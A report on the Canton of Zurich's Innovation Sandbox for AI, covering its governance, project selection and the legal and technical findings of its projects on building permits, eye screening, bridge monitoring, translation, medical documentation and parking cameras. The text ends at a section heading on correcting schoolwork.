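# The Canton of Zurich's Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence

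## What is the sandbox, who runs it and how does it choose projects?

The Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence ("the sandbox") is a programme of the Canton of Zurich in Switzerland. Since 2022 its staff have helped companies, research institutes and public bodies test AI applications and find out which laws apply to them. The canton's Office for Economy runs the sandbox through the division that promotes Zurich as a business location. The team completed ten projects in two rounds, on subjects ranging from parking cameras to medical reports. Another eight have been under way since September 2026.

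A company or institute that brings its own AI application (hereafter an AI provider) can expect two kinds of help. A lawyer on the team works through the rules that apply to the application, often data protection law and another area such as copyright or medical device law. The team also looks for a test partner, meaning a public body or an operator that can supply data, a site or users. On the programme's web page, the Canton of Zurich's *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the canton presents practical testing as what distinguishes the sandbox from many schemes abroad. This description fits most of the projects, but two of the five completed in the 2024–2026 round consisted of legal analysis because the conditions for a live test were missing.

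The sandbox does not pay AI providers, and they bring their own staff. *Play & Learn*, the Canton of Zurich's final report on the first round, published in September 2024, explains that the canton wanted participants who were seeking knowledge and thought payment would attract some for the wrong reasons. The programme's budget does cover extras such as hardware, outside legal expertise and services from other technology firms. The sandbox has no central computing platform where developers can run code. Instead, the team arranges data and technical services for each project.

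Each project must comply with existing data protection and public law, without exemptions, and go through the usual political steps, including city council resolutions where a city takes part. Partly because of these requirements, some projects in the first round took the full year and a half available.

### Four kinds of sandbox

The word "sandbox" has no settled meaning. Many software developers think of a technical environment for trying out code, while regulators tend to think of a time-limited test outside the normal rules, supervised by an authority. The European Union's AI Act has formally defined an "AI regulatory sandbox" since 2024, but the Zurich founders started almost three years earlier and had to define theirs themselves.

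They answered with a scheme based on whether the sandbox gives legal guidance and whether it gives data. Raphael von Thiessen, who led the programme through its first two rounds, presented the scheme as a grid in *Play & Learn* (2023), a conference talk that shares its title with the later report.

| | No data | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal guidance** | Regulatory sandbox | Innovation sandbox |
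| **No legal guidance** | No sandbox | Open data sandbox |

The grid explains the programme's name and is a fair description of the service, but it does not show whether any rules are relaxed, which many people would ask about first. In a regulatory sandbox, as the term is usually used, an authority guides or supervises the testing of a new product, in some cases with rules relaxed. Two such schemes could fall in the same cell of the grid even if only one suspends legal requirements.

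Two common instruments for loosening rules are experimentation clauses and no-action letters. An experimentation clause is a legal provision that lets an authority suspend or adapt certain rules for a limited test. A no-action letter is a regulator's written assurance to a company that it will not act against a particular project, although the rules still apply. The founders found neither instrument in the fields of law relevant to them. They could have asked for new legislation, and the Canton of Zurich acknowledges in its report on the first round that they might have launched the sandbox while working on new instruments. They chose to start under existing law and issued the first call for projects five months after the formal launch.

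The choice to work within existing law means the team cannot test promising ideas that are not yet legal, so it cannot learn much about whether the rules blocking them are good ones. The Canton of Zurich's *Build & Share*, the final report on the second round, from May 2026, lists this among the programme's limitations and asks politicians to clarify how tests beyond the existing framework could take place under strict supervision.

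The sandbox is also limited because the Office for Economy, which runs it, does not regulate AI, so its results are not binding decisions by a competent authority. A data protection authority with its own sandbox could give a firm a definite answer on data protection. The Office for Economy can involve that authority and also examine how product safety, data protection and sector rules apply to a single application, from the municipal to the EU level. The founders considered this breadth more valuable than definite answers in one area, since nearly every AI application involves several areas of law. For similar reasons, they kept the sandbox open to all sectors.

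Ordinary Swiss law therefore governs every project, and Switzerland has no general AI statute. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), describes a sector-by-sector approach. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in March 2025 and plans to adopt it mostly by changing existing sector laws, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The federal government was still preparing the binding measures on 28 October 2026, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Which data protection law applies depends on who handles the data. Private parties and federal bodies come under the Federal Act on Data Protection, while cantonal and municipal bodies in Zurich come under the cantonal data protection law (IDG). The same tool can therefore fall under one law in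 a private practice and another in a city hospital. The cantonal parliament passed a total revision of the IDG on 23 March 2026 by 153 votes to 24. Three weeks later the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) sent the implementing ordinances out for consultation, including one on a register of algorithmic decision systems, according to its *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)* (2026). The ten completed projects ended before the vote, so any that came under the IDG were subject to the older act, in force since 2008.

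### Founders, team and money

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, people from public administration, business and research formed a working group to find ways of promoting AI in the canton. The group chose a test environment early, without a concrete idea of how one would work. The team then interviewed sandbox operators in countries including the United Kingdom and France, along with start-ups and public offices that might take part. The foreign operators warned that they had asked too much of applicants and scared some off.

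According to the canton's later account, the first call for projects ran from March to June 2022. *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), a notice from the time by the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, gives the opening date as 19 April, which is probably correct.

A steering committee of eight institutions rates the applications and chooses the projects. Six of the eight are the same in both final reports:

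- the Office for Economy, the Statistical Office and the Department for Digital Administration of the Canton of Zurich
- the Office for Economy of the neighbouring Canton of Schwyz
- the ETH AI Center, at the federal technical university in Zurich
- the entrepreneurship initiative of ZHAW, a university of applied sciences

In its report on the second round, the Canton of Zurich names two different pairs of organisations for the remaining two committee seats. A footnote lists swissICT, an IT industry association, and the Digital Society Initiative. The imprint lists the Zurich Metropolitan Area Association, an association of public bodies from eight cantons, and the University of Zurich's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law. The imprint repeats the list from the first round word for word, so it may be left over from then. However, swissICT was already involved before the second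 round, since the Greater Zurich Area, the region's investment promotion agency, listed it as a partner at the launch. All four organisations have been involved in the programme, but it is unclear which two sat on the committee in the second round. The canton also writes that the membership has hardly changed since 2021.

The core team consists of a programme lead who is a generalist, a legal expert, a data scientist and a communications expert. The legal expert, Stephanie Volz, comes from the University of Zurich's law and technology centre, and the data scientist, Patrick Arnecke, from the cantonal Statistical Office. The canton has also listed both institutions on the steering committee. The team assembles a different group around this core for each project. It brings in supervisory authorities for early feedback, hires specialists for particular legal questions, and sometimes engages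 a technical firm to build a prototype.

Until mid-2026, the Office for Economy supplied the staff and the Zurich Metropolitan Area Association paid for carrying out the projects. The canton gives no amount for either contribution in its two final reports. It describes budgeting as a practical difficulty because the team works out what a project needs as it goes along and cannot estimate its cost at the start.

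The association's funding ended in mid-2026. According to the Canton of Zurich's *About the Innovation Sandbox*, the Office for Economy is continuing the sandbox from 2026 to 2029 because the cantonal government decided to strengthen Zurich as a location for AI. The money used to come from a region of eight cantons, and the projects reflected this. One of the first took place in Frauenfeld, in the Canton of Thurgau, and another was with the commercial register of the Canton of Schwyz. In 2023 von Thiessen expected the sandbox to expand to several cantons next, but the programme has since moved in the opposite direction, at least in how the committee rates projects.

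### From application to project

Each round starts with a public call, which stayed open for two to three months in the first round. Before the second call, so many organisations got in touch that the team began talking to them in advance to check whether their ideas suited a sandbox.

Applicants must have their own AI technology and the expertise to go with it, have a base in Switzerland, and accept that there is no payment. They may submit only one project and must agree to publish the results, but not their code or other intellectual property. In the second round, the partners decided early which material was confidential, and the team published only what all of them had approved. At the launch, the canton also ruled out clinical studies and requests only for technical or conceptual consulting, and gave priority to applicants from the metropolitan region.

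Applicants fill in a short online form describing their organisation, its work in AI and roughly what they would like to try. The form is short because of the warning from the foreign teams, and because the sandbox team does not think anyone can describe a project in detail before it has begun.

The team then interviews the applicant for 30 minutes to judge its motivation, its knowledge of the field and how mature the application is. After two rounds, the canton considers these interviews essential and would not select projects on the short written form alone.

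The steering committee then rates every application against ten criteria, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". All ten count equally:

1. Readiness for testing: how mature the project is.
2. Regulation: how much legal know-how it could produce.
3. Data use: whether it could draw on data from the public administration.
4. Social value: whether it could lead to AI services in the public interest.
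5. Innovation: whether it brings business, research and administration together.
6. Transferability: whether the results would help in other sectors or uses of AI.
7. Relevance to public administration.
8. Necessity: whether the project needs the sandbox in order to happen.
9. Technical feasibility, including hardware and models.
10. Non-technical feasibility, including access to data and political sensitivity.

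Only the seventh criterion has changed. The Canton of Zurich's *Selection Criteria for AI Projects in the Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required the committee to consider how relevant the results would be to cantons, cities and municipalities in the Zurich metropolitan area. Since April 2026, the canton's *Selektionskriterien für KI-Vorhaben der Innovation-Sandbox für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) has required it to consider their relevance to public administrations in the Canton of Zurich, including its cities and municipalities. The timing fits the change of funder. The new wording probably has little effect on any one application, because the criterion counts for a tenth of the rating and an office in Thurgau often has the same problems as one in Zurich.

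Some of the criteria conflict. A firm whose application is ready for testing could often manage without help, which lowers the application's score on necessity. Legal learning, the programme's first stated aim, counts no more than the availability of hardware. The committee and the project team can correct for these problems because they use the ratings only to draw up a shortlist, which they then discuss in depth. The team tries to point rejected applicants to other help, such as a suitable authority or technology firm. It can also merge similar proposals, as it did in the first round with a self-driving tractor and a robotic lawnmower, and with two translation tools.

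Not every selected project goes ahead. The team recruits test partners mostly after it has accepted an application, so the committee rates access to data before anyone has promised to provide it. Two projects failed at this stage in the first round. A technology company that was expected to share mobility data for a model of CO2 emissions could not spare the staff, and a public office withdrew from a project on searching legal documents. The team stopped three more projects in the second round: a platform for preparing pupils for school entrance exams, chatbots for highly regulated fields, and a tool for detecting deepfakes. Two of them had no partner for a live test. The other was closer to a research project and needed funding, which the sandbox does not provide.

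### Three calls compared

| Call | Applications | Projects started | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Phase I) | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| 2024 (Phase II) | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| 2026 (Phase III) | 57 | 8 | still running |

The figures of five for Phases I and II count completed projects, while the eight for Phase III counts selected ones. Phase II also began with eight, so Phase III will end with five too if it loses as many along the way. Demand has clearly grown. Applications more than doubled between the second and third calls while the number of places stayed about the same, so roughly one application in seven led to a project in 2026, compared with one in three in 2024.

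The canton writes in its Phase II report that going from five projects to fifty would take far more staff. No project can start between calls. The canton says calls come about every year and a half, but those of 2022, 2024 and 2026 were closer to two years apart, which is a long wait for a firm working on AI. The canton has proposed more frequent calls, among other improvements.

Start-ups submitted most of the proposals in the first two calls, and large companies submitted only a few. Public administration was the most common field in both calls, with five proposals each time. These covered translation, search, tax tools and several chatbots. Health proposals rose from two to four after the team sought applicants through a digital health centre in Bülach, north of Zurich. The weaker health proposals were for general-purpose chatbots without a defined task.

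Only one of the first 45 proposals came from finance, although the canton is known for its banks. In a later talk, also titled *Play & Learn*, von Thiessen lists an "AI-based finance assistant" among the proposals of 2024, which is presumably the one. The canton guesses that financial technology firms already have their own lawyers and data, and it explains the scarcity of large companies the same way. This is plausible, but the canton cites no survey of firms that did not apply. The duty to publish might also put off a bank, as might the fact that a business promotion office cannot speak for the financial regulator.

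In the third call, most applications came from health, followed by core administration and then construction and planning, the canton announced on 2 June 2026 (Canton of Zurich, *KI-Sandbox*, 2026). Several applicants proposed tools for AI governance, which help an organisation keep its own use of AI responsible and legal. The canton takes this as a sign that organisations increasingly want guidance on AI governance.

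### The projects of Phase III

The committee chose eight projects from the 57 applications, and they have run since September 2026. Two are in health and care. One team is looking for where AI could most reduce the workload of staff who care for people outside hospitals, for instance in planning and documentation. The other is examining whether an AI avatar can help explain a treatment to patients before they decide on it.

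Three projects deal with work inside offices and organisations:

- AI support for spatial planners who have to weigh competing interests, and for the authorities that review their reasoning
- AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, for handling applications to a public office, with a caseworker receiving recommendations that can be traced
- an open-source AI product called Spark, as a case study in what an organisation needs in order to run such software securely and supervise its agents

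Two more concern contact with the public: live speech translation for police, teachers, health workers and officials, and AI that gives basic legal information to people without a lawyer. The last is about robots with cameras and microphones in public spaces. It aims to bring different groups together to agree on where these robots may collect data, and will produce a guideline or a set of requirements.

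None of the eight projects is in finance, although in its Phase II report the canton had named the sector as a candidate for a targeted call. Agents and avatars are new to the programme, which concentrated on image recognition in Phase I and added generative AI in Phase II. Several project teams have to work out which parts of a task must be left to a person, which matters more once software can prepare a whole case file. The Canton of Zurich says it is publishing results as they come in. By early December 2026 it had listed no project report from Phase III.

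## What happened when AI was tested in offices, a hospital and on infrastructure?

Five of the ten completed projects tested AI in offices, a hospital and infrastructure inspection. The most recent of these dealt with building permits. The team tested eight AI models on real plans, built a prototype and worked out what a public authority may leave to software.

### Can AI read a building plan?

Municipalities handle most building applications in the Canton of Zurich. Many applications are incomplete or contain mistakes, and officials then have to suspend the case, even when it is clear what the applicant wants to build. The rules differ between municipalities, and in small ones often only a few people have the expertise. The company Nokema proposed using AI to ease the process. Byte Studio did the technical development, the engineering firm Gossweiler Ingenieure contributed its experience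 of planning and permits, and the City of Kloten supplied several real applications with the applicants' consent.

The team first tested how well existing models read plans. According to the Canton of Zurich's April 2026 project report, *AI for building permits*, the team wrote questions about the documents for an apartment building and set a correct answer for each. It put the same questions to three models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, and ran each query three times to see whether the answers varied. A separate language model then compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 10. The team ran 3,336 tests in all, which works out at 139 questions if every model received all of them.

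The questions covered five skills. The results below follow the German edition, the Canton of Zurich's *KI bei Baubewilligungen*, because the English edition repeats the entry on extracting information where the entry on spatial understanding should be.

| Skill | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial understanding | Which way does a balcony face? | Reliable |
| Understanding context | Is this a floor plan or a section? | Reliable in most examples |
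| Extracting information | What are the scale and the floor areas? | Works if the resolution is high enough, but measuring distances to roads or boundaries does not work consistently |
| Measuring and calculating | Do the partial dimensions add up to the total? | Unreliable on complex plans, reliable for reading out a stated distance |
| Counting | How many windows are there? | Error-prone on complex façades, good when colours mark the items |

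The models had trouble with distances because they interpreted reference points, scales and drawing styles differently. Large or dense plans also lost detail because the models can only process images up to a certain resolution. It helped to split the task into smaller steps, so that a model first found the legend, then identified the relevant symbols, and then counted them. Where architects already have a digital model of the building, the canton recommends checking its data directly with fixed rules instead of using AI to extract the same numbers from a PDF.

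The Canton of Zurich published the scores only in anonymised charts because the sample was small. Different models came first on accuracy, speed, cost and consistency. A municipality therefore cannot use the published comparison to choose a product, although it can ask the sandbox team for the technical report. All eight models date from 2025 and have successors, which may no longer fail at counting and measuring. The canton also concludes that AI cannot reliably check a whole application in one step. The weak results on some tasks make this plausible, but the team had considered a one-step check unrealistic from the start and tested only the separate tasks.

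### A pre-check for solar panels and heat pumps

The team narrowed the prototype's scope to the notification procedure (Meldeverfahren), which lets an owner report a small project to the authority and build without a formal permit if the project meets the legal requirements. Eight types of project normally qualify, including solar installations, heat pumps and public charging stations. But in a protected townscape or near a forest, for example, the same project may need a full permit or involve the canton as well as the municipality. If several such conditions are present, the most demanding procedure applies. At present, a municipal specialist checks maps and other documents for each case.

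The prototype takes the applicant through four steps:

1. The applicant enters an address, and the software shows the site on a map.
2. The applicant picks one of the eight project types. The software retrieves the zones and protections that apply to the site and uses if-then rules to find the right procedure.
3. The applicant uploads the required documents. The software checks that none are missing, and generative AI can examine their content, for instance whether the site plan has the correct scale or shows the heat pump.
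4. The applicant downloads a report, corrects the application and submits it separately, because the prototype has no link to the official platform.

In one example of the third step, the AI checked a manufacturer's data sheet for a solar module. It counted a mention of anti-reflective glass as evidence of low reflectivity, a checklist item, and flagged the lack of pictures of other parts, such as the inverters. This kind of task suits a language model because manufacturers describe the same property in different words.

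In the second step, the software only has to look up the answer in the canton's existing table of which procedure applies in which circumstances. The same address and project type give the same result every time, and an official can trace that result back to a rule. The team left generative AI out of this step because it may give different answers to the same question and its reasoning is harder to check. The canton reports no direct comparison of the two methods for this step, so its preference for fixed rules is a judgement about what suits the task, not a measured difference in accuracy.

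Fixed rules still depend on good data. Some municipal lists of protected buildings are missing from the public register of land restrictions, and the register sometimes differs from the binding zoning rules. Municipalities also interpret the same requirement differently, and a building on no list may still deserve protection. The prototype includes notes about the gaps in the register.

The Canton of Zurich puts the cost of running the AI at 0.1 to 2 centimes per query and less than 2 francs per application for an extensive pre-check. The staff time needed to set up and supervise the system can cost much more, and the canton doubts that generative AI is worthwhile for checks that take a person very little time. It writes that the pre-checks reliably catch many formal errors, but it gives no error rate and leaves open whether 95 percent correct would be enough or whether applicants need 99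 percent. Accuracy matters a great deal for the project's purpose, because false warnings may lead applicants to ask the authority more questions.

### Why the authority still decides

Under current law, the authority must decide whether a project needs a permit or only a notification, and it may not delegate that decision to an AI system. According to the Canton of Zurich, the same legal requirements apply to fixed rules and to generative AI. The procedure the prototype finds in its second step is therefore only guidance, even if the rule behind it is simple. Software may check whether documents are complete, compare them with the relevant standards and prepare the facts for an official. The authority must also be able to give reasons that the applicant and an appeal body can examine. Giving such reasons is easier with a fixed rule.

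The Federal Act on Data Protection gives people a right to have a person review a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The act does not bind municipal offices. The canton found no equivalent in cantonal data protection law but derives a similar duty from the constitution, including the right to be heard. By the federal standard, a check for completeness would probably not be serious enough to require review, but the choice of procedure might be. The English edition wrongly puts both below the threshold.

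If an AI recommendation leads to an unlawful decision, the municipality or canton is liable to the people affected, although it may be able to recover money from the software supplier. Even a voluntary pre-check carries some risk because applicants may rely on a result that looks official, so the canton advises authorities to make clear that the check is not binding. If software wrongly clears a project and the authority does not intervene, an owner who acted in good faith may have a constitutional claim to protection, unless the mistake was obvious.

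The prototype was not an official service when the project ended. According to Immo-Invest's *Zurich tests AI in the building permit process* (2026), the canton is using the results to develop eBaugesucheZH, the platform that will be compulsory for all building applications from April 2027. The canton plans to try individual AI applications in pilot municipalities. The Canton of St. Gallen has cited the Zurich findings on pre-checks.

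The canton's Building Directorate commissioned a second study from FHNW, a university of applied sciences. That study also found that fixed rules could deliver many of the improvements without generative AI, Immo-Invest reports. This gives the project some support, but the two studies are not fully independent, because three people from the FHNW institute behind the second one also advised the sandbox project.

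### Eye screening in a city hospital

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is one of the main causes of avoidable blindness, as Tahm Spitznagel, a research doctor at the eye clinic of Stadtspital Zürich, notes in the Canton of Zurich's *Digitale Augenklinik*. Patient numbers are rising and specialists are scarce, so AI to examine retinal images would save them a lot of routine work. The clinic worked with the Spross foundation, which supports ophthalmology, to find out what a hospital would need to use such a system. The Canton of Zurich's *Digital Eye Clinic*, the English edition of the project report from December 2025, covers the medical, technical, regulatory and ethical conditions.

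The team developed a framework for evaluating AI diagnostic products, which other medical fields could also use. It found no commercial provider that met the strict requirements of a public hospital, so it built its own modular platform from open-source technology. The AI models run locally, which means a hospital does not have to send retinal images, which are highly sensitive health data, to an outside AI company. Experienced ophthalmologists assessed the output because technology firms often cannot judge medical results themselves. The main legal point was that data protection law and medical device law both applied, so the team had to examine them together.

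In its press release on the second round, the Canton of Zurich states that locally run models can contribute reliably to diagnosis. It gives no accuracy figures there or in the project summary in its final report. Without them, it is hard to know what "reliably" means. A hospital needs to know how often a screening tool misses people who have the disease and how often it sends healthy people to a specialist.

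The Canton of Zurich counts the eye clinic among the projects that involved testing under real operating conditions, but such testing falls short of routine use. In an undated interview with the investment firm Globalance, someone who appears to be from the project said the team would use AI diagnosis in daily practice only after settling questions such as who owns the data and where the hospital may store it. The canton lists the platform among the results that others can develop further and suggests radiology and dermatology as possible next fields.

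### A railway bridge and a runway

Many bridges are decades old, and inspectors still examine them mainly by eye, according to the Canton of Zurich's web page *Phase II*. The company irmos technologies proposed using sensors to track how a bridge vibrates, so that engineers could detect fatigue early and better judge how much load it can bear. The test was originally planned for a municipal footbridge, but the partner withdrew. The railway company Schweizerische Südostbahn (SOB) then provided the Reidholz railway bridge in Wädenswil.

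The sensors recorded the actual loads from passing trains. The Canton of Zurich describes the result as the first precise, data-based picture of the bridge's condition. The team used it to develop scenarios for the bridge's remaining service life, which SOB can use to plan maintenance and investment. Without measured loads, engineers have to rely on assumptions about how much trains strain the bridge, and may underestimate how long it will last or how urgently it needs repairs.

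The canton's summary of the project gives no estimate in years and no example of a decision that SOB changed as a result. The value of vibration data was not always obvious to specialists. The canton advises linking such data to a concrete decision from the start and using sensors alongside on-site inspections. The team also examined liability, data protection and the legal side of operating the sensors.

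An earlier project, reported on in November 2023, looked at damage to the runway at the Dübendorf military airfield. IBM Research supplied algorithms for detecting cracks, and the company pixmap took the drone images. The sandbox team had first compared several drone operators because the algorithms needed very high-resolution images.

The runway images are still useful, although the 2023 algorithms are now mainly of historical interest. IBM Research turned the images into an annotated dataset for testing inspection models. The Canton of Zurich reports that the dataset is publicly available on platforms for sharing models and data, such as Hugging Face, so anyone can try a newer model on the same images. The canton's *Phase I*, the web page on the first round, still has readers request the high-quality image data by email, so the public dataset may not include everything.

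To use drones routinely to detect cracks, the airfield would also have to train staff and change its maintenance procedures, the Canton of Zurich explains in its report on the first round. The project did not cover this work.

### Translation for public offices

In the two-part translation project, the company Neur.on worked with the commercial register of the Canton of Schwyz, and Textshuttle worked with the Integration Office of the Canton of Zurich. Both offices use specialised vocabulary and may handle sensitive information. The main legal question was therefore whether staff may put such texts into a generic online translator. The February 2024 project report includes guidelines on this.

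The team tried three ways of adapting translation software to an office. They fine-tuned an existing model, which means they trained it further, on 20,000 extracts from the commercial register. They also used feedback from human experts to improve translations, and let staff set their preferred terms by hand. Certified translators then compared the output of several tools with human translations in blind tests in several languages.

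These tests took a lot of time, and the Canton of Zurich itself calls the results unrepresentative. The results are also out of date, because language models have improved greatly since early 2024. An office choosing a tool today would have to repeat the comparison, but it could use the same procedure.

The register translation has spread further than most of the projects. The Canton of Zurich reports that several cantons now use it. Commercial register extracts are fairly similar across Switzerland, which probably made this easier. The sandbox does not aim to continue projects after the test, so the partners were responsible for expanding its use.

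### Projects without a test partner

The team dropped five projects in the first two rounds, four of them because it could not secure a test partner. In Phase I, a public office left the legal search project after confirming that it would take part. In Phase II, the team and the AI providers agreed to end three of the projects.

Some completed projects had the same difficulty. The bridge project lost its first partner. A project on correcting schoolwork spent months looking for primary schools until Swiss EdTech Collider, an education technology network, helped. The team found no operator willing to test inspection robots, so that project became a legal analysis. Strict data protection requirements prevented the medical documentation project from running a test in a public hospital.

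The sandbox covers most of the extra costs for test partners, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Partners still have to find staff time, provide access to data and get internal approval, which the Canton of Zurich writes are hard to predict. It calls the reliance on test partners the greatest dependency in its approach. Offices that volunteer are also likely to be more interested in AI and better prepared than the average office, so a tool that worked in Kloten or Schwyz could work less well in a municipality that has to adopt it.

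The canton argues that the dropped projects were still useful because the companies met authorities and potential users and received guidance on the rules. Jan Bühlmann, founder of the exam preparation company GoGymi, agrees. He says the sandbox gave the company access to public authorities and sped up its study of AI's impact in education.

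## What do the reports say about data protection and other law?

The other five completed projects mainly produced legal answers about medical notes, parking cameras, schoolwork, self-driving farm and garden machines, and inspection robots. The medical project shows the legal work in the most detail because it applies each set of rules to one kind of product.

### Which law applies to a doctor's notes?

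Many doctors dictate their findings, which trained staff then type up and organize. Speech recognition and language models can now do much of this work. Several hospitals and practices were already piloting such tools, but they had the law checked separately and came to different conclusions. MPAssist, a company that sells AI for medical reporting, applied to the sandbox in summer 2024 and became the case study. The Canton of Zurich's project report, *AI in medical documentation* (December 2025), gives AI providers and hospitals a shared starting point. Ten specialists advised on it, including staff of the University Children's Hospital and the cantonal health department.

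The Federal Act on Data Protection covers private practices, and the cantonal data protection law covers public hospitals. But a private hospital with a public service mandate comes under the cantonal law, and a hospital with mixed ownership may have to follow different laws in different departments.

The two laws rest on similar principles, but a public hospital needs a legal basis for processing data and can rely on patients' consent only in exceptional cases. It must also assess the risks to patients before any processing and submit AI projects to the data protection officer for a prior check. A private practice must do such an assessment only if the risk is high, which the canton expects for many medical AI tools that do more than administrative work.

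Under either law, nearly everything in a medical report is health data and needs special protection. Even a patient's name next to a doctor's counts as health data. Some AI providers suggest removing the identifying details first, since neither law covers fully anonymous data. Stephanie Volz, the sandbox's legal expert, considers this "practically unfeasible" for medical reports. In a small town, a postcode and a rare disease may be enough to identify someone, and AI makes it easier to combine such details. Removing all of them would leave a report of little use. Data protection law still applies if a code replaces the patient's name, because someone holds the key that links the two.

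### Do patients have to know or agree?

Swiss law contains no explicit duty to tell patients about AI. If software types up a dictation that a secretary used to type, a medical practice does not have to inform patients separately or ask for their consent. It may have to inform them if they deal with a chatbot directly, or if the AI helps with diagnosis or treatment. It needs their consent if the tool supports medical decisions and creates particular risks for the patient, and may also need it to use the data for research. These medical law rules also apply to public hospitals.

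The Canton of Zurich is less clear about cloud services. It says that passing data to a cloud company under a processing contract is not disclosure to a third party, but elsewhere it names a cloud company as an example of a third party that patients may have to be told about. It also says that a private practice does not need consent to use a cloud service as long as it follows the general rules, in particular by informing patients. A practice that uses a cloud service should therefore tell patients about it, even if it need not mention the AI.

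### Medical secrecy and the cloud

Data protection law allows a practice to contract an outside company to process its data, but the practice remains responsible. The contract must limit what the company does with the data, specify where it processes them, regulate subcontractors and give the practice a right to inspect.

Professional secrecy rules are often harder to satisfy. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, doctors and nurses may share what patients tell them only with their auxiliaries, the people who help with their work under their direction. Relying on patients' consent instead is rarely practical, because the medical practice would need it each time it processed their data and would have to offer an alternative to patients who refuse.

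The employees of a cloud company can become auxiliaries if they sign a confidentiality agreement and the practice or hospital brings them into its chain of command, but this is often difficult to arrange with a large company. The alternative is to encrypt the data so that the cloud company cannot read them. This is simpler for storage than for speech recognition, because speech recognition software has to process the content. The canton sees promise in confidential computing, which protects data in secured hardware even during processing, but acknowledges that such solutions are not always feasible and can be expensive. Running the software on an internal server, as the eye clinic did, avoids outside access, but the hospital then has to secure the server itself.

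The advice on foreign clouds differs between private practices and public hospitals, so an encrypted product that is acceptable in a private practice could be inadvisable in a public hospital. A private practice may use a cloud in a country that Switzerland considers to have adequate data protection, which includes the EU states. Certified US companies also qualify, while others need special contract clauses. However, because of professional secrecy, no US company may have access to the reports, and the encryption key must stay with the practice in Switzerland. The canton advises public hospitals to keep health data in Europe if possible and to avoid US companies subject to the CLOUD Act, a law that lets US authorities demand data under certain conditions.

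In November 2026 the cantonal government adopted a cloud strategy for the administration, according to Inside IT's *Zürich definiert Cloud-Strategie* (2026). The strategy sorts services into four levels, from global clouds to those the canton runs itself. It allows global clouds even for health information, with stronger protection, according to Netzwoche's *Zürich sieht globale Clouds auch für sensible Daten vor* (2026). This is more permissive than the sandbox's advice to public hospitals. But the strategy covers the canton's directorates and State Chancellery, so it does not directly change hospitals' position. Nor can a canton override the Criminal Code. A hospital could still point to the strategy as a sign that the canton thinks safeguards can make global clouds acceptable.

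The report cites section numbers from the old cantonal data protection act, and the revised act numbers some sections differently. For example, the Canton of Zurich's list of related amendments changes one reference from section 7 to section 11.

### When does the software become a medical device?

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients, but not if it only stores, communicates or searches data in a simple way. These exceptions are hard to apply to language models, and the authorities have no uniform interpretation yet. The Canton of Zurich therefore examines eight uses.

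| Use | Usually not a medical device if the software | May be or is a medical device if the software |
|---|---|---|
| Typing up a dictation | only turns speech into text | highlights terms or writes summaries |
| Improving a report's language | changes only style and layout | adds medical content or alters a diagnosis |
| Writing notes from a consultation | only transcribes the conversation | changes the medical content or supports decisions |
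| Combining several sources | arranges the information and shows where it came from | analyses trends or draws medical conclusions |
| Answering questions about a patient's file | finds passages and repeats them unchanged | suggests diagnoses or treatments |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | – | does this at all |
| Billing | assigns codes for payment | checks whether a treatment was medically justified |
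| Inviting patients to appointments | follows a fixed schedule | decides from medical findings whom to invite |

The most useful functions are often the hardest to classify. A doctor who records a consultation probably wants a short, structured note rather than a full transcript. To write one, the software has to select what is medically relevant, and it may leave something out or add false information. The canton says the boundary is much harder to draw once the software summarises. How the software is used can also change its classification. For example, a diagnosis that the AI generated for billing may affect treatment if a hospital copies it into a medical report without checking it.

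The canton's main safeguard is to have a professional check every text. However, the canton reports that early users sometimes skip this check for lack of time, so a provider cannot rely on it to catch every mistake.

If software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe and performs as intended. (The English edition calls these requirements the "General Product Safety Regulation", which is a different EU law.) The four risk classes are I, IIa, IIb and III, and software that suggests diagnoses presumably belongs in IIa or higher. From IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certified quality management system and approval from a body in the EU, because Swiss bodies have been unable to certify such products since 2021. Such software also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if the manufacturer sells it in the EU. Hospitals that build software for their own use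 face lighter requirements.

The canton advises AI providers to get a written opinion on classification early and to separate the medical functions from the rest, so that only the medical modules need approval. It also advises against building medical devices on general-purpose language models, because their makers' terms usually exclude professional health use. A provider that ignores these terms risks liability for the model's false statements. The canton suggests using models trained for medicine instead. Two of its examples, Med-PaLM 2 and BioGPT, date from 2023 or earlier, so a provider should treat the list as an illustration and compare current models.

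### A roundtable in place of a hospital test

The team could not test the software with patient data in a public hospital, partly because under the rules above the hospital would have needed a legal basis, a prior check and a way to keep the cloud company from reading the reports. The project therefore produced legal guidance but did not measure how accurate the notes are or how much time they save.

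The sandbox team held a roundtable with more than ten start-ups and the responsible data protection authority, according to the Canton of Zurich's report on the second round. AI providers rarely have direct access to such authorities, and these start-ups had similar questions, so one meeting could replace many separate enquiries. The team also consulted Swissmedic, the Swiss agency for medicines and medical devices. No product received approval at the roundtable, and a public hospital still has to submit its own project for a prior check.

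### Parking cameras in Frauenfeld

Many cities lack data on how full their parking spaces are, which makes it hard to plan traffic or guide drivers to a free space. Cameras with image recognition can supply this data, but they may also film people and number plates. The project in Frauenfeld looked for ways to use such cameras responsibly in public spaces. Frauenfeld is in the Canton of Thurgau, so it has to follow that canton's data protection law, not Zurich's.

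The Canton of Zurich published the resulting best practices in January 2024. They are based on privacy by design, or building data protection into a system from the start. The principle suits parking well because the city only needs to know whether a space is occupied, not whose car is in it. For example, a system can use images too coarse to show a face or number plate and delete them after counting the cars.

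The Canton of Zurich reports that Frauenfeld tested the system extensively, now uses it in regular operation and has expanded it. The image recognition was already mature when the project began. In the canton's experience, infrastructure, access to data and integration into daily work are usually harder than the AI itself. Parking was legally easier than medical notes because a parking system can discard personal details that a medical report has to keep.

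### Correcting schoolwork

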